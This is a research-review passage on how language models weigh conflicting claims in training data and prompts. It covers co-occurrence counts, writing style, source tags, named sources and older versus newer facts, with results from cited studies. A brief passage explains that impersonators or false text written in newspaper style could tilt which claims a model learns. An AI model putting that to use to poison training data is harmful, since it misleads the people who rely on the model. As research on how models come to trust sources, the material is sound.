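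To find out how much models rely on such shortcuts, Elazar and colleagues examined 32 models of an older type that fills in a blank in a sentence. For BERT-base, Google's 2018 model, they estimated that having the exact sentence in the training text raised the chance of the corresponding answer by about 3 percentage points. The chance rose by 12.4 points if the answer was the one that most often went with the question's wording, and by 18.5 points if it was the one that most often appeared with the subject (19.8 for the larger BERT). They made these estimates by comparing similar cases rather than retraining the models, so the results hold only if nothing outside the analysis affected both the counts and the answers. Still, some of the errors are hard to explain in any other way, such as BERT answering France when asked what Paris is *not* the capital of.

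Counting co-occurrences can also overstate how much text contradicts a fact. In BERT's training text, Paris shares a sentence with France 31,535 times and with Germany 3,042 times. If every co-occurrence counted as a claim about which country Paris is in, nearly 9% of the claims would place it in Germany. The true share must be close to zero, since most of the sentences that mention Paris and Germany are presumably about wars, treaties and train routes.

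More recent models make similar errors. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked six chat models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. In about 20 to 40% of the wrong answers, the model's answer appeared alongside the subject more often than the right one did. A model might name a film's producer instead of its director. The training data weren't available, so the counts come from Wikipedia. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, found a similar bias in fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on plain statements of new facts tended to learn which words occur together instead of how they are related, so they could answer simple questions but had trouble reasoning with the facts.

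A raw count also leaves out how often the subject appears without the answer. *Beyond Scaling* (2025) gives the example of Csepel SC, a Hungarian sports club with headquarters in Budapest. The club and the city appear together in only 172 paragraphs, but those are 43% of all the paragraphs about the club, and the model's accuracy on the fact was about 66%. The model had low accuracy on other pairs of names that often appeared together, because each name was far more common on its own. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that a fact's share of the text about its subject matters as well as the number of documents.

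### From missing support to rival claims

None of this evidence measures how well a learned fact resists contradiction. When a model fails on a fact with ten documents, it usually hasn't learned the answer and is guessing, whereas a model trained on contradictory claims may have learned both answers. Recall scores also can't distinguish between facts that are already well known. A fact with 10,000 documents and one with a million may both be recalled every time, yet under frequency matching the same amount of contradicting text would lower the probability of the first far more. A high correlation between document counts and recall therefore doesn't rule out that either fact could be easily overridden. The cleanest counts come from Wikipedia, which is especially unsuitable for studying contradiction because Gottesman and colleagues chose it partly for containing few contradictions.

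They did test whether a contradictory prompt could override what the model had learned. They put a false statement such as "The capital of France is Rome" before the question, and the model gave the false answer most often when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in training. Fouilhé and colleagues also found that models were more likely to keep the memorized answer for more frequent facts, though the effect varied across models. So the number of documents about a fact does seem to affect how likely a model is to keep its learned answer, at least when the false claim is in the prompt.

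Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, studied something closer to a conflict within the training data. They invented 50 pairs of people and further trained three existing models of about 3 billion parameters on 40 sentences about each person. Both people in a pair were connected with the same two institutions. For the first person, 2 sentences connected them with one institution and between 2 and 28 connected them with the other, with five different amounts tested. For the second person, the two institutions were swapped. The remaining sentences were neutral, which kept the total at 40.

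The test prompt gave the biographies of both people and asked which one fitted a description that was true of only one of them. The description also mentioned one of the two institutions, but both biographies listed it, so it didn't help identify the right person. The researchers measured how much more the model favored the wrong person when the description mentioned that person's stronger institution than when it mentioned the other one. Preferences are differences in the names' average log-probability per token, and the slope is the rise of a fitted line from the lowest dose to the highest.

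| Model | Preference at equal exposure | Preference at 28 sentences to 2 | Mean slope | Slopes of the three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | 0.002 | 0.064 | 0.054 | 0.020 to 0.099 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.232 | 0.221 | 0.159 to 0.338 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.013 | 0.564 | 0.531 | 0.359 to 0.618 |

All nine slopes are positive. Since every run of a given model started from the same weights and only the balance of the sentences changed, the extra exposure must have caused the shift. But the training sentences never contradicted each other, because a person can have ties to two institutions. Each run also updated only the last four blocks of the network, and training the whole network might give different slopes.

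At the highest dose, changing the institution in the question multiplied the odds of the wrong name by about 1.76 per token in Ministral-3, but only by about 1.07 in Llama-3.2. The mean slopes differ almost tenfold, even though the models were of similar size and had trained on the same sentences. So a number of documents that changes one model's answer may have almost no effect on another's.

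## Conflicting biographies: writing style, spelling and named sources

Counting the documents on each side of a conflict treats a newspaper article and a forum post alike. To test whether the kind of text also matters, researchers have to keep the counts equal and write each side in a different style. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Formality is Favored*, using biographies of invented people.

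### Two lives for each person

The researchers invented 1,000 names and gave each one two sets of facts that disagreed on birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer. With help from GPT-4, they wrote 50 templates in each style, each with room for all five facts. In one of the printed examples, a newspaper-style text gives Olivia Hamilton's place and year of birth as Nanjing, 2012. A novel-style text that begins "Once upon a time" gives Paris, 1803, and a text full of misspellings gives Tokyo, 1878.

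To compare two styles, the researchers used different templates to write five biographies from each set of facts. Each person therefore had ten biographies in the training data, split evenly between the two sides. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, Meta's 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, for five passes over these texts. The names were invented, so the model had no earlier knowledge that could favour either side.

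Afterwards they compared short, plain test sentences in pairs. Sentence s_A might state the birthplace from the newspaper version, and s_B the birthplace from the novel version. Over N such pairs, the preference score is

Pr(A, B) = (1/N) Σ 1[p(s_A) > p(s_B)],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the model gives s_A the higher probability and 0 if it doesn't. Expressed as a percentage, 50 is neutral. This is pair accuracy again, but each style gives only one value for each fact, so split answers can't inflate it. It still counts wins and ignores their size.

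Frequency matching predicts a score of 50. Cues don't obviously change this prediction, because a model that has learned to give one answer after newspaper prose and another after a novel's prose should favour neither after a plain test sentence. A score well above 50 would suggest that the style of the training text affected how well the model learned the facts in it.

### Formal styles win more comparisons

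| First style against second | Plain test sentences | Birth dates only | Other four facts | Novel-style test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers, novels | 63.9 | 80.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Newspapers, social media | 60.7 | 77.6 | 56.5 | 63.1 |
| Scientific reports, novels | 61.8 | 75.5 | 58.4 | 64.2 |
| Scientific reports, social media | 59.1 | 76.0 | 55.0 | 59.6 |
| Newspapers, scientific reports | 50.3 | 48.3 | 50.9 | 50.8 |
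| Social media, novels | 50.2 | 52.9 | 49.5 | 49.3 |
| Good spelling, poor spelling | 59.5 | 74.5 | 55.7 | not reported |

Models favored claims from biographies written in a formal style (newspaper or scientific report) over claims from those in an informal style (novel or social media). The two formal styles did equally well, as did the two informal ones. Models also favored correct spelling over bad spelling, by about the same margin.

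Birth dates account for a good part of these differences. Without them, newspapers' lead over social media shrinks from 10.7 points to 6.5, and good spelling's lead shrinks from 9.5 to 5.7. Perhaps dates are harder to memorize, since there were 67,200 possible dates and only 100 possible values for each of the other facts. Any difference in how well the model learns from a style would then show up in dates first. But the novel-style test doesn't fit this explanation very well.

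Li and colleagues tested whether the model was simply matching the style of the question, since plain test sentences might resemble newspaper prose more than fiction. They rewrote the test sentences in a novelist's manner, with people born "under the bright sky of" some city, which should have raised the novels' score if style matching explained the results. Newspapers still scored higher than novels, by 64.8 to 35.2. The average stayed steady, but scores on individual facts changed a great deal. The newspapers' score fell from 80.1 to 57.0 on birth dates and rose from 63.7 to 83.5 on degree subjects. Someone who tested only birth dates would have concluded that the wording of the question made a large difference.

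In Pythia, a family of open models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size. It reached 77.3 in the 6.9-billion-parameter version, the highest of the four models of about 7 billion parameters that Li and colleagues compared. That version's preference for good spelling was only 53.3, the weakest of the four, so the two preferences don't rise together. Two models tested in Chinese, on translated templates, scored 57.2 and 60.1 for the newspaper preference. In a further test, each life had ten different versions, each written in a different style. The version with the highest probability was most often written as a textbook, newspaper, scientific report or Wikipedia-style article.

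Formal texts may be easier to learn from. When Li and colleagues trained the model on one style at a time, with no contradictions, it learned the facts faster from newspaper and scientific prose and ended with higher accuracy. A novelist's sentence surrounds a birth date with other words, and the misspelling "hiyer edukashun" is a poor cue for the name of a university. If this explains the result, the model favors formal sources because their templates are clearer, and it has no general preference for formality.

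### The agreement hypothesis

Li and colleagues propose a different explanation. In pretraining data, claims made in newspapers and scientific reports tend to recur in other documents, while most events in novels do not. A model could pick up this pattern and later learn more from a text whose features usually accompany claims repeated elsewhere in the data.

Next-token training could well produce such a habit. If a model stores a newspaper's claim in a form it can use in any context, its loss falls on every later document that repeats the claim. A fact about a fictional character is useful almost only inside the novel, so storing it in that form reduces the loss very little. Training should favor a style whose claims are false but consistent with one another just as much as one whose claims are true, as it did with coherent errors in the arithmetic corpora.

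*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* offers the related idea that truthful writers share features a model can learn to recognize as a group. As evidence, it reports that fine-tuning a model on one set of facts made its answers more truthful on topics outside that set. This would be hard to explain if the model stored each fact separately.

To test their own hypothesis, Li and colleagues needed a cue the model had not seen before, so they began each biography with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper. They took the names from two lists, A and B, and then divided the invented people into two groups.

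Each person in the evidence group had two conflicting biographies, one from an A newspaper and one from a B newspaper. They also had further biographies with no named source, of which m agreed with A and n agreed with B. At a ratio of 9 to 1, A's version of a person's life appeared in ten texts and B's in two. People in the test group had only the two newspaper biographies, so any preference the model showed between them had to come from what it had learned about the newspapers from other people's biographies.

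The score on the test group was close to 50 with equal support and rose as the support for A's newspapers became more lopsided. At 9 to 1, it kept rising with training until about the tenth pass through the data, then levelled off, so the model needed many repetitions to learn the cue.

The model also developed a preference based on volume numbers when every biography cited the same paper, "Global News", with a volume number below 1,000 for A and above 1,000 for B. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that models can develop preferences by comparing numbers. But the model may have relied only on the number's length, since numbers below 1,000 have at most three digits and those above it have at least four. Either way, it learned a cue other than a particular name.

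The position of the source seems to matter. When the newspaper's name came at the end of the biography, the model's internal representations no longer separated A's texts from B's. A model predicts each token from the ones before it, so a source named after the facts can't help it predict them.

The last experiment compared newspapers and novels again. Without supporting texts, the model preferred the newspaper version, as before. The preference disappeared when texts in the evidence group supported both styles equally, and reversed when they agreed with the novels nine times out of ten. This counts against the idea that the model prefers newspaper templates merely because they are clearer, since they should have been just as clear in the balanced run. It is the best evidence in the paper that the preference comes from a learned association, and that evidence about other people's lives can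 change it.

These experiments all used fine-tuning. The reversal shows that a short final stage of training can create or undo a style preference, but not that the original preference arose in the same way. Testing that would require altering a pretraining corpus so that, for instance, its newspapers disagreed with everything else, which Li and colleagues say would have cost too much. The texts are also synthetic, and real newspaper articles and novels differ in subject as well as style.

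### Random tags for reliable and unreliable sources

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, used cues with even less meaning. They took 4,000 famous people from a database, replaced their names with random aliases, and fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two kinds of text. Definitions stated who an alias was, for example that "xyz" was Cleopatra. Question-and-answer pairs used only the alias, for example pairing a question about what xyz did with the answer "Queen". Each definition began with one of two tags, random six-character strings that, unlike a disclaimer in plain English, had no meaning for the model until training gave them one.

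In the first stage, definitions marked with a reliable tag always matched the answers to the questions, while those marked with an unreliable tag never did. If the unreliable tag introduced "abc" as Socrates, the answers about abc might describe someone who had lived in the United Kingdom. The model could therefore learn that only the reliable tag helped to predict other documents.

The second stage introduced new aliases with definitions but no questions. Some definitions had the reliable tag and others the unreliable one, but nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered more accurately for those defined with the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions, each with new tags and aliases.

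Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and usually requires an algorithm designed for the purpose. Here, ordinary training in the first stage changed what the model learned from new text in the second. The training loss on definitions was nearly identical for the two tags, so the model had learned to reproduce both kinds about equally well, but it used one kind more than the other to answer other questions. A low loss on a false document therefore doesn't show that a model will answer as if the document were true.

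The effect was absent when each tag was right half the time, and it grew as the tags became more reliable. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and was larger in bigger ones. It also appeared in a small model trained from scratch on a number game and in an image classifier, so it isn't specific to web text. For most questions, however, it appeared only if the person's real name came last in the definition.

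There are two main explanations, and both could be right. The first concerns gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the weights. In the first stage, learning a reliable definition and learning the answers about that alias require compatible adjustments, so training may settle in a region of weights where their gradients are similar. A later update on a new definition with the reliable tag would then also improve the answers that follow from it. The researchers measured the gradients before the model had seen the new definitions and found that they were better aligned for the reliable tag. Larger batches, which should weaken the tendency to settle in such regions, also weakened the effect, but they lowered accuracy overall, so that result is hard to interpret.

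According to the second explanation, the model stores definitions with different tags in slightly different ways and learns to retrieve mainly the useful ones. The researchers looked for evidence of this by training a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activity while it read a question. In the standard word order, the probe could not identify which tag had introduced the alias. The model therefore probably does not look up the tag when it answers, although the different storage might still affect the answer without a lookup.

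One result fits neither account. When asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better with definitions that followed a third tag, which first appeared in the second stage, than with those that followed the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they can't explain this. When they trained on both stages' data together, the model did better with the reliable tag.

### Other tests of source cues in training

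*Taken out of context* (2023) describes a similar experiment with named sources and the largest version of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters). Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. For 40 of these, additional text with no named source agreed with one outlet or the other. The researchers then asked the model about the remaining 20.

| How often the other text agreed with TechNews | How often the model gave TechNews's description |
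|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

This effect is much stronger than that of style in Li and colleagues' experiment. TechNews and BusinessNews had described each test chatbot equally often, yet TechNews's 75% record was enough for the model to favor its description almost every time. The 92% is a share of answers, not a probability, and the model only had to recall a description. When the researchers combined source reliability with the harder task of acting on the description, their early results were inconclusive.

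*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets such findings as inference to an explanation. On this view, the training data contain a source's statements and facts that support or contradict them, and the source's reliability is the hypothesis that best explains both. This interpretation describes what the model achieves, and could be true whichever of the two mechanisms is responsible.

Other work has found much weaker effects. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports on models fine-tuned on many generated documents that treat a false claim as true. In response to the work on implicit meta-learning, the researchers rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or none at all. The choice of sources made no real difference to how far the models adopted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered adoption somewhat on some tests,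 but those rewrites also made the documents more generic, so the wording may not have been the cause.

The conflict with the earlier results may be smaller than it looks. In each version of the corpus, all the documents had the same kind of source, so the model never had to choose between a credible document and a dubious one. The fine-tuning data also didn't include other texts that supported the famous institutions and contradicted the fictional ones. Any preference for credible sources would have had to come from pretraining, and was apparently too weak to matter.

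Evidence from pretraining itself is indirect. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that models learn more from the same amount of text if each document begins with its web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org. One proposed reason is that the model learns which sources are useful and gives them priority. Another is that the labels only help it group documents, without indicating their quality. Topic labels generated by another model worked about as well as domains, which suggests that grouping explains much of the gain. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that the domain, which usually reflects format and quality, and the rest of the address, which usually reflects topic, each helped. Neither result shows which claim a model would favor if two domains contradicted each other.

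### Sources named in the prompt

Conflicts inside a prompt are easier to study because they require no training. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that described the same fictional person, place or object but differed in one value, and asked which value was right. They first measured the probability of each answer with no sources named, then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much the probabilities changed. If the probability of answer A rises from 50% to 60% when its table is attributed to a government agency and B's to a social media account, the preference for the agency is 10 percentage points.

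Every model favoured a table with a source over one without. Overall, they ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts, and 11 of the 13 models ranked both government and newspapers above the other two. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. When the options included "Can't be answered", the sensible reply, nine models gave it a probability of 20% or less.

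Schuster and colleagues then set one table from a government, the strongest type of source, against two identical tables from different social media accounts, the weakest type. All 13 models switched to the social media claim, with an average shift of 33.9 points. Repeating the text mattered far more than adding a second source. The shift was still 30.0 points when both tables came from the same account, but only 6.2 points when two accounts shared a single table, and in that case the models still preferred the government's claim.

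Telling the models to weigh credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough. Fine-tuning worked better. In one small model, combining it with a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition by 78% when a government source contradicted social media, without weakening the model's preference for the government source.

A related test suggests that merely mentioning an answer can move a model towards it. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions, with prompts that reported a predictor's answer and reliability. At 25%, the level of chance with four options, the prediction carries no information, and at 0% it rules the answer out. Two models still moved substantially towards the predicted answer in both cases. They also moved further at a stated reliability of 1% than at 5%, so they can't have been using the number consistently.

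### Do corpus counts explain the rankings?

The rankings of sources presumably come from training, and the simplest guess is that models favour the names that their corpora mention most in connection with quality. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested this for news outlets. They first showed that the preferences exist by asking models to choose the article with the best journalistic standards. The models changed their choices when the researchers swapped the outlets' names but not the articles. Larger models had stronger preferences, and these were very similar from one model to another.

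Khan and colleagues then searched ten public pretraining corpora for documents that contained an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts didn't match the rankings. Fox News appeared in many such documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in few but ranked high.

This rules out a crude form of the majority rule but provides little evidence for or against the agreement hypothesis. These co-occurrence counts don't distinguish criticism of an outlet from praise, while the hypothesis concerns how often an outlet's claims recur in the rest of the corpus, which nobody appears to have measured. The models' own training data were not public, so the ten corpora are stand-ins. Post-training also contributes, since two models built on the same Llama base but trained differently afterward had markedly different preferences.

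### What a reliable-looking source can offset

When the numbers of documents were equal, formal style won about 59 to 64% of comparisons in LLaMA-2. No experiment here varies both style and number during training, for example by setting two newspaper-style documents against eight social media posts about the same fact, so we don't know how many extra documents would cancel the advantage. On this evidence, style may be little more than a tie-breaker.

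A source with a nearly perfect record can have more influence. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a version in which the reliable tag was right 95% of the time. In the exceptions, an alias had a definition with the reliable tag and five question-and-answer pairs that contradicted it. When asked who these aliases were, the model gave the defined name more often than it did for aliases whose definitions were correct but had the unreliable tag. The tag had more influence than the five pairs, although the pairs contradicted the definition only by implication and never gave a different name. In prompts, by contrast, repeating the weaker source's claim just once was enough to outweigh a government label. Prompts and training work differently, so one result doesn't predict the other, but together they give no reason to expect a source's respectable appearance to outweigh a large majority of opposing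 claims.

Any text with the right features also gets the advantage, whoever wrote it. Khan and colleagues found that models treated web addresses and account names resembling an outlet's real name similarly to the name itself, and warn that impersonators could exploit this. Newspaper style is even easier to copy. How much a false claim gains from copying it depends on how the true claim is written. If the true claim appears only in a handful of forum posts, and the false one appears equally often in newspaper style, the scores for LLaMA-2 suggest that the model would prefer the false claim in about three comparisons out of five. A well-documented fact usually appears in newspapers, textbooks and encyclopedias already, so copying their style only removes the false claim's disadvantage in style, and it would still have to overcome appearing in fewer texts.

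In the balanced run, newspaper style lost its advantage once the other texts contradicted articles in that style as often as they supported them. If enough false text imitated newspaper style, honest newspapers could lose the advantage too. This effect took a small fine-tuning set in the experiment, but it might take an enormous amount of text in pretraining.

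## Office holders who were replaced: older text against newer text

Newspapers from 2010 name Nicolas Sarkozy as president of France, and newspapers from 2013 name François Hollande. Each report was correct when it appeared, and the two contradict each other only if the reader ignores the dates. A web corpus contains both, often on undated pages. The prediction that a model will favor the more recent claim is ambiguous, because "recent" has two meanings here.

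### Written later and seen later

A claim can be recent because someone wrote it recently or because the model saw it late in training. The latest-exposure rule concerns only the order of training. Developers usually shuffle a pretraining corpus, so a document's date doesn't affect when the model sees it. Suppose 1,000 documents a year name the current holder of an office, and the corpus covers the former holder's eight years and the successor's first two, giving 8,000 documents for the former holder and 2,000 for the successor. After shuffling, every long stretch of training has about the same four-to-one mix, and the last document on the question has only a 20% chance of naming the successor. The latest-exposure rule therefore gives the newer text no advantage, and if anything favors the older text because there is more of it.

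If developers continue pretraining the finished model on one more year of text, the 1,000 new documents about the successor are both the last written and the last seen. If the model then switches to naming the successor, it may be responding to the documents' position in training, to dates in the text, or to both.

### 8,746 changes of office holder

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, studied what models do after ordinary pretraining, using 8,746 changes of office holder from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The changes happened between 2010 and 2024 and cover heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. The earlier holder must have served at least 180 days, and the next holder's term must have begun within 60 days of the end of the earlier one, which excludes long vacancies.

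The researchers tested four base models: Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They asked each model a plain question, such as "Who is the head of state of France?", and a dated one, such as "As of 2013, who was the head of state of France?", with a date from the newer holder's term. They then compared the probabilities of the two holders' names, averaging the log-probability over each name's tokens so that long names had no disadvantage.

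On the plain question, the older holder was favoured in 53.0% to 54.4% of cases, depending on the model. This is weak evidence of a bias towards the past. A model that had read about neither person would probably score near 50%, and some of the offices are obscure (the benchmark's subjects include two different places called Fântânele). In some comparisons, both answers are out of date, because an office that changed hands several times can supply several entries. For example, one entry covers Hollande's succession to Sarkozy in 2012, but Emmanuel Macron took over in 2017, so neither name is correct for a question in the present tense.

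A model may give an outdated answer because it never learned the newer fact, or because it learned the fact but ranks it below the older one. To separate these cases, Hossain and colleagues kept a change of office holder only if the model gave the newer holder's name an average log-probability of at least −3 per token (about 5% per token) after the dated question. They counted a conflict when the model ranked the older holder first on the plain question and the newer holder first on the dated one.

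The filter is lenient. A three-token name can pass with a total probability of e⁻⁹, or about 0.012%, and the later tokens of a name are often easy to predict from the first. A newer name that passes is therefore a plausible continuation, but not necessarily one the model would produce. When the models answered freely with greedy decoding, they often produced a definition or other text without a name, and no change to the prompt consistently produced the newer holder. Llama's conflict rate also depends on the threshold, and is 13.9% at −2 and 8.7% at −4.

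### Shares of different totals

| Model | Ranks older holder first (share of all changes) | Conflict (share of all changes) | Passes the filter (share of all changes) | Conflict (share of changes that pass) | Newer holder first after adding a date (share of conflicts that pass) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 4.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.4% | 3.6% | 39.8% | 7.1% | 78.2% |
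| Mistral-7B | 54.0% | 6.0% | 64.6% | 8.5% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% | 7.3% | 66.1% | 10.3% | 80.5% |

The last column covers only a small part of the outdated answers, so it does not show that a date repairs most of them. Llama ranked the older holder first for about 4,720 of the 8,746 changes. The filter kept about 5,780 changes, of which 596 (10.3%) were conflicts. Adding a date put the newer holder first in 80.5% of those conflicts. That is about 480 changes, or roughly a tenth of the 4,720 outdated answers.

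Dating the question made little difference over the whole benchmark. Llama ranked the newer holder first for 46.0% of changes on the plain question and 50.5% on the dated one. It switched to the newer holder for 7.3% of changes, so it must have switched away from the newer holder for about 2.8%.

Selection also inflates the 61 to 81% recovery rate. A change counted as a conflict only if the newer holder had already moved ahead on one dated question, so a high rate is not surprising. The failures may be more informative. The recovery test reworded the date by putting the year in front of the plain question, and that was enough to lose 19% to 39% of the conflicts.

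Telling the models to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact worked much less well, recovering only 15% to 42% of the same conflicts. This makes sense if the models are predicting text. The current president is Sarkozy in a page from 2010 and Hollande in a page from 2013, so the word "current" does little to predict the name. A year is a useful cue because it narrows the choice. The date result is fair evidence that, for the 101 to 596 conflicts in each model, the weights held information about the newer holder that the plain question did not bring out.

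### Does the older fact win because more text states it?

Hossain and colleagues suggest that older facts may have an advantage because more training text about them has accumulated. In the example where 8,000 documents name the former holder and 2,000 name the successor, frequency matching gives the former holder a probability of 80%, and greedy decoding returns the former holder every time. At the same rate of coverage, the successor would need eight years in office to be named in as many documents. New articles may even help the former holder a little, since a report about an appointment often names the person who left.

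The paper tests this explanation only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families, without counting the documents for each office holder. The conflict rate rises from the smallest model to the largest, but the models also differ in training data, tokenizer and cutoff date (when their training text ends).

In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021. Llama, which has a later cutoff, also had a substantial rate for 2022 to 2024. This timing gives some support to the accumulated text explanation, because a successor who took office shortly before the cutoff has some coverage but not much, while one who took office after it has none. Heads of state had the highest conflict rate in every model, up to 23.5% in Llama, perhaps because they get a great deal of coverage and a model can only have a conflict about people who appear in its training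 data.

The models rarely had conflicts over the same facts, which fits the explanation less well. Together they had conflicts on 1,287 changes, but all four shared only six. If the balance of text on the public web decided the matter, models that all learned from web text should agree more often. Many of the conflicts may have been between nearly balanced answers, since even random changes to a network's internal activity flipped 18% to 31% of them. Hossain and colleagues note that Mistral and Llama shared 193 conflicts while the two Qwen models shared only 38, and suggest that similar training dates matter more than similar design. But Mistral and Llama had more conflicts to begin with. Both overlaps are about five times what chance would give, so the comparison doesn't show whether training dates or design matter more.

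### Old pages in new crawls

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence about accumulated text in *Dated Data*. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is lower the better a model predicts a text. They call the month with the lowest perplexity the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

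The models were early open ones. RedPajama's training data included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the model predicted versions from mid-2019 best. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents matched versions from before 2023. Most of these came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for pretraining. A 2023 crawl contains many Wikipedia articles from as far back as 2016 because other websites had copied them and never updated them. Deduplication, the step that removes repeated documents, missed some exact copies and many that differed only in spacing or citation numbers.

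Comparing two sets of Pythia models comes close to an experiment on the amount of text. The first set was trained on the Pile, which contains three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and it predicted the March 2020 versions of pages best. The second set was trained on a deduplicated Pile, without the extra copies. It had no sharp optimum at March 2020 and predicted earlier versions better, so repeating one version had shifted the first set towards it. The results are perplexity scores, which reflect a page's wording as well as its facts, so they don't show which name either set would give for an office holder.

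These corpora are now old, and no later study seems to have repeated the count of outdated copies. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that vocabulary, topics and document length drifted steadily over the years in three newer corpora built from Common Crawl. Models predicted text less well the further it was in time from their training data, and the decline was greater for models trained on older text and tested on newer text than for the reverse. This difference could arise because newer crawls still contain much old material, though other causes are possible.

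The problem also affects continued pretraining. A new crawl includes older text, so a developer who updates a model with it adds old claims along with new ones.

### The same records in two orders

A direct test of the latest-exposure rule would train one model on statement A and then on a contradictory statement B, and another on B and then A, with equal numbers of each statement. No published experiment appears to do exactly this within a single pretraining run. The closest is *Specialists Learn Faster* (Zhao and Zhu, 2026), which kept the records the same and changed only their order.

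Their corpora describe invented people whose employers and other details change between 2000 and 2024, with 1,000 records for each person. They trained models of 110 to 682 million parameters on these records, either in chronological order or shuffled. A second set of corpora used invented software tools instead of people and 25 version numbers instead of years. They trained some models from scratch and others starting from a model already trained on shuffled records.

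| Test with a 110-million-parameter model | Latest value given, recent records in order | Latest value given, recent records shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Software tools, trained from scratch | 98% | 26% |
| Software tools, continued pretraining | 99% | 76% |
| People, continued pretraining | 93% | 22% |

The questions behind these figures gave no year or version number. The two models in each row were trained on the same records, so the majority rule predicts no difference between them. Only the order of the records differed, and it had a large effect in two rows and a smaller one in the other. Before its continued pretraining, the model in the last row gave the latest value for 25% of questions. More training on shuffled records therefore didn't help, while a short stage with each person's recent records in order nearly solved the problem.

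These tests compare newest-last order with random order, not with newest-first. Another of Zhao and Zhu's runs comes closer to a reversal. It went through a fully chronological corpus five times, so each new pass jumped from the 2024 records back to those from 2000. On every pass, the model did well on questions about the years it had just seen, then forgot them. Old and new values displaced each other equally readily. The latest-exposure rule describes these small models well, regardless of which claim is more up to date.

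The chronological models also made little use of dates, although every record in that run had one. Zhao and Zhu explain this with information theory. Let V be the value in a record, such as an employer, I the person and attribute, and Y the year. The benefit of knowing the year, within a given stretch of training, is

R = H(V | I) − H(V | I, Y),

where H is the uncertainty that remains about V. Suppose a stretch has 50 records that give one employer and 50 from a different year that give another. A model that ignores the year has one bit of uncertainty per record, while a model that uses it has none, so R is one bit. If all 100 records give the same employer, R is zero. In the chronological corpus, 99% of consecutive records about a person agreed, and R was at most 0.01 bits. After shuffling, only about 20% agreed and R was 0.69 bits.

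So shuffling removes the advantage of the newest claim on undated questions and pushes the model to learn which claim goes with which date. The models Zhao and Zhu trained on shuffled text answered dated questions well about every period. This may also be why adding a year helped with some of the office holders, since the models in that test were presumably trained on shuffled text.

Training order also affected how hard it was to replace a value the models had learned. Zhao and Zhu repeatedly trained each model on one sentence containing a new value until the new value became more probable than the old one. Among models trained without dates, the smallest needed a median of 51 steps if its records had been in order and 88 if they had been shuffled. The largest needed 49 and 118, respectively. These numbers can't be converted into an amount of counter-text, because repeating one sentence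 is different from training on many documents. But they suggest that experiments on models trained in an artificial order could underestimate how much counter-text it takes to change an ordinary model's answer.

The effect of order is unusually clear in synthetic records, because each claim comes in a long block with nothing to contradict it, but there is also some evidence from real text. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6 billion parameters on Common Crawl snapshots, either in date order or shuffled, and tested them on more than 7,000 questions about facts that change. The models trained in date order had consistently more up-to-date knowledge and about the same general ability as the shuffled models. The shuffled models did best on older periods, possibly because older facts recur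 more often in the data. If so, both repetition and order matter, and training in date order partly offsets the advantage of older claims.

### Traces of training order

A model could also keep information about when it learned something. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested this by giving 16,000 famous people random aliases, dividing them into six sets and fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on one set after another. They then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed questions about the aliases. The average activity for each set lay along a line in the order of training. Probes trained on this activity could tell aliases in the first set from aliases in the last about 90% of the time, even for aliases they had not trained on.

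When the researchers trained the model on one of the earlier sets again, that set moved to the most recent end of the line, so a set's position doesn't show when the model first saw it. Training on a set for 15 passes instead of 5 also moved it closer to that end. The line may reflect how strongly the model has learned something as well as how recently, although differences in the model's confidence did not fully explain the positions. After 30 more passes over all six sets mixed together, the probes were still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

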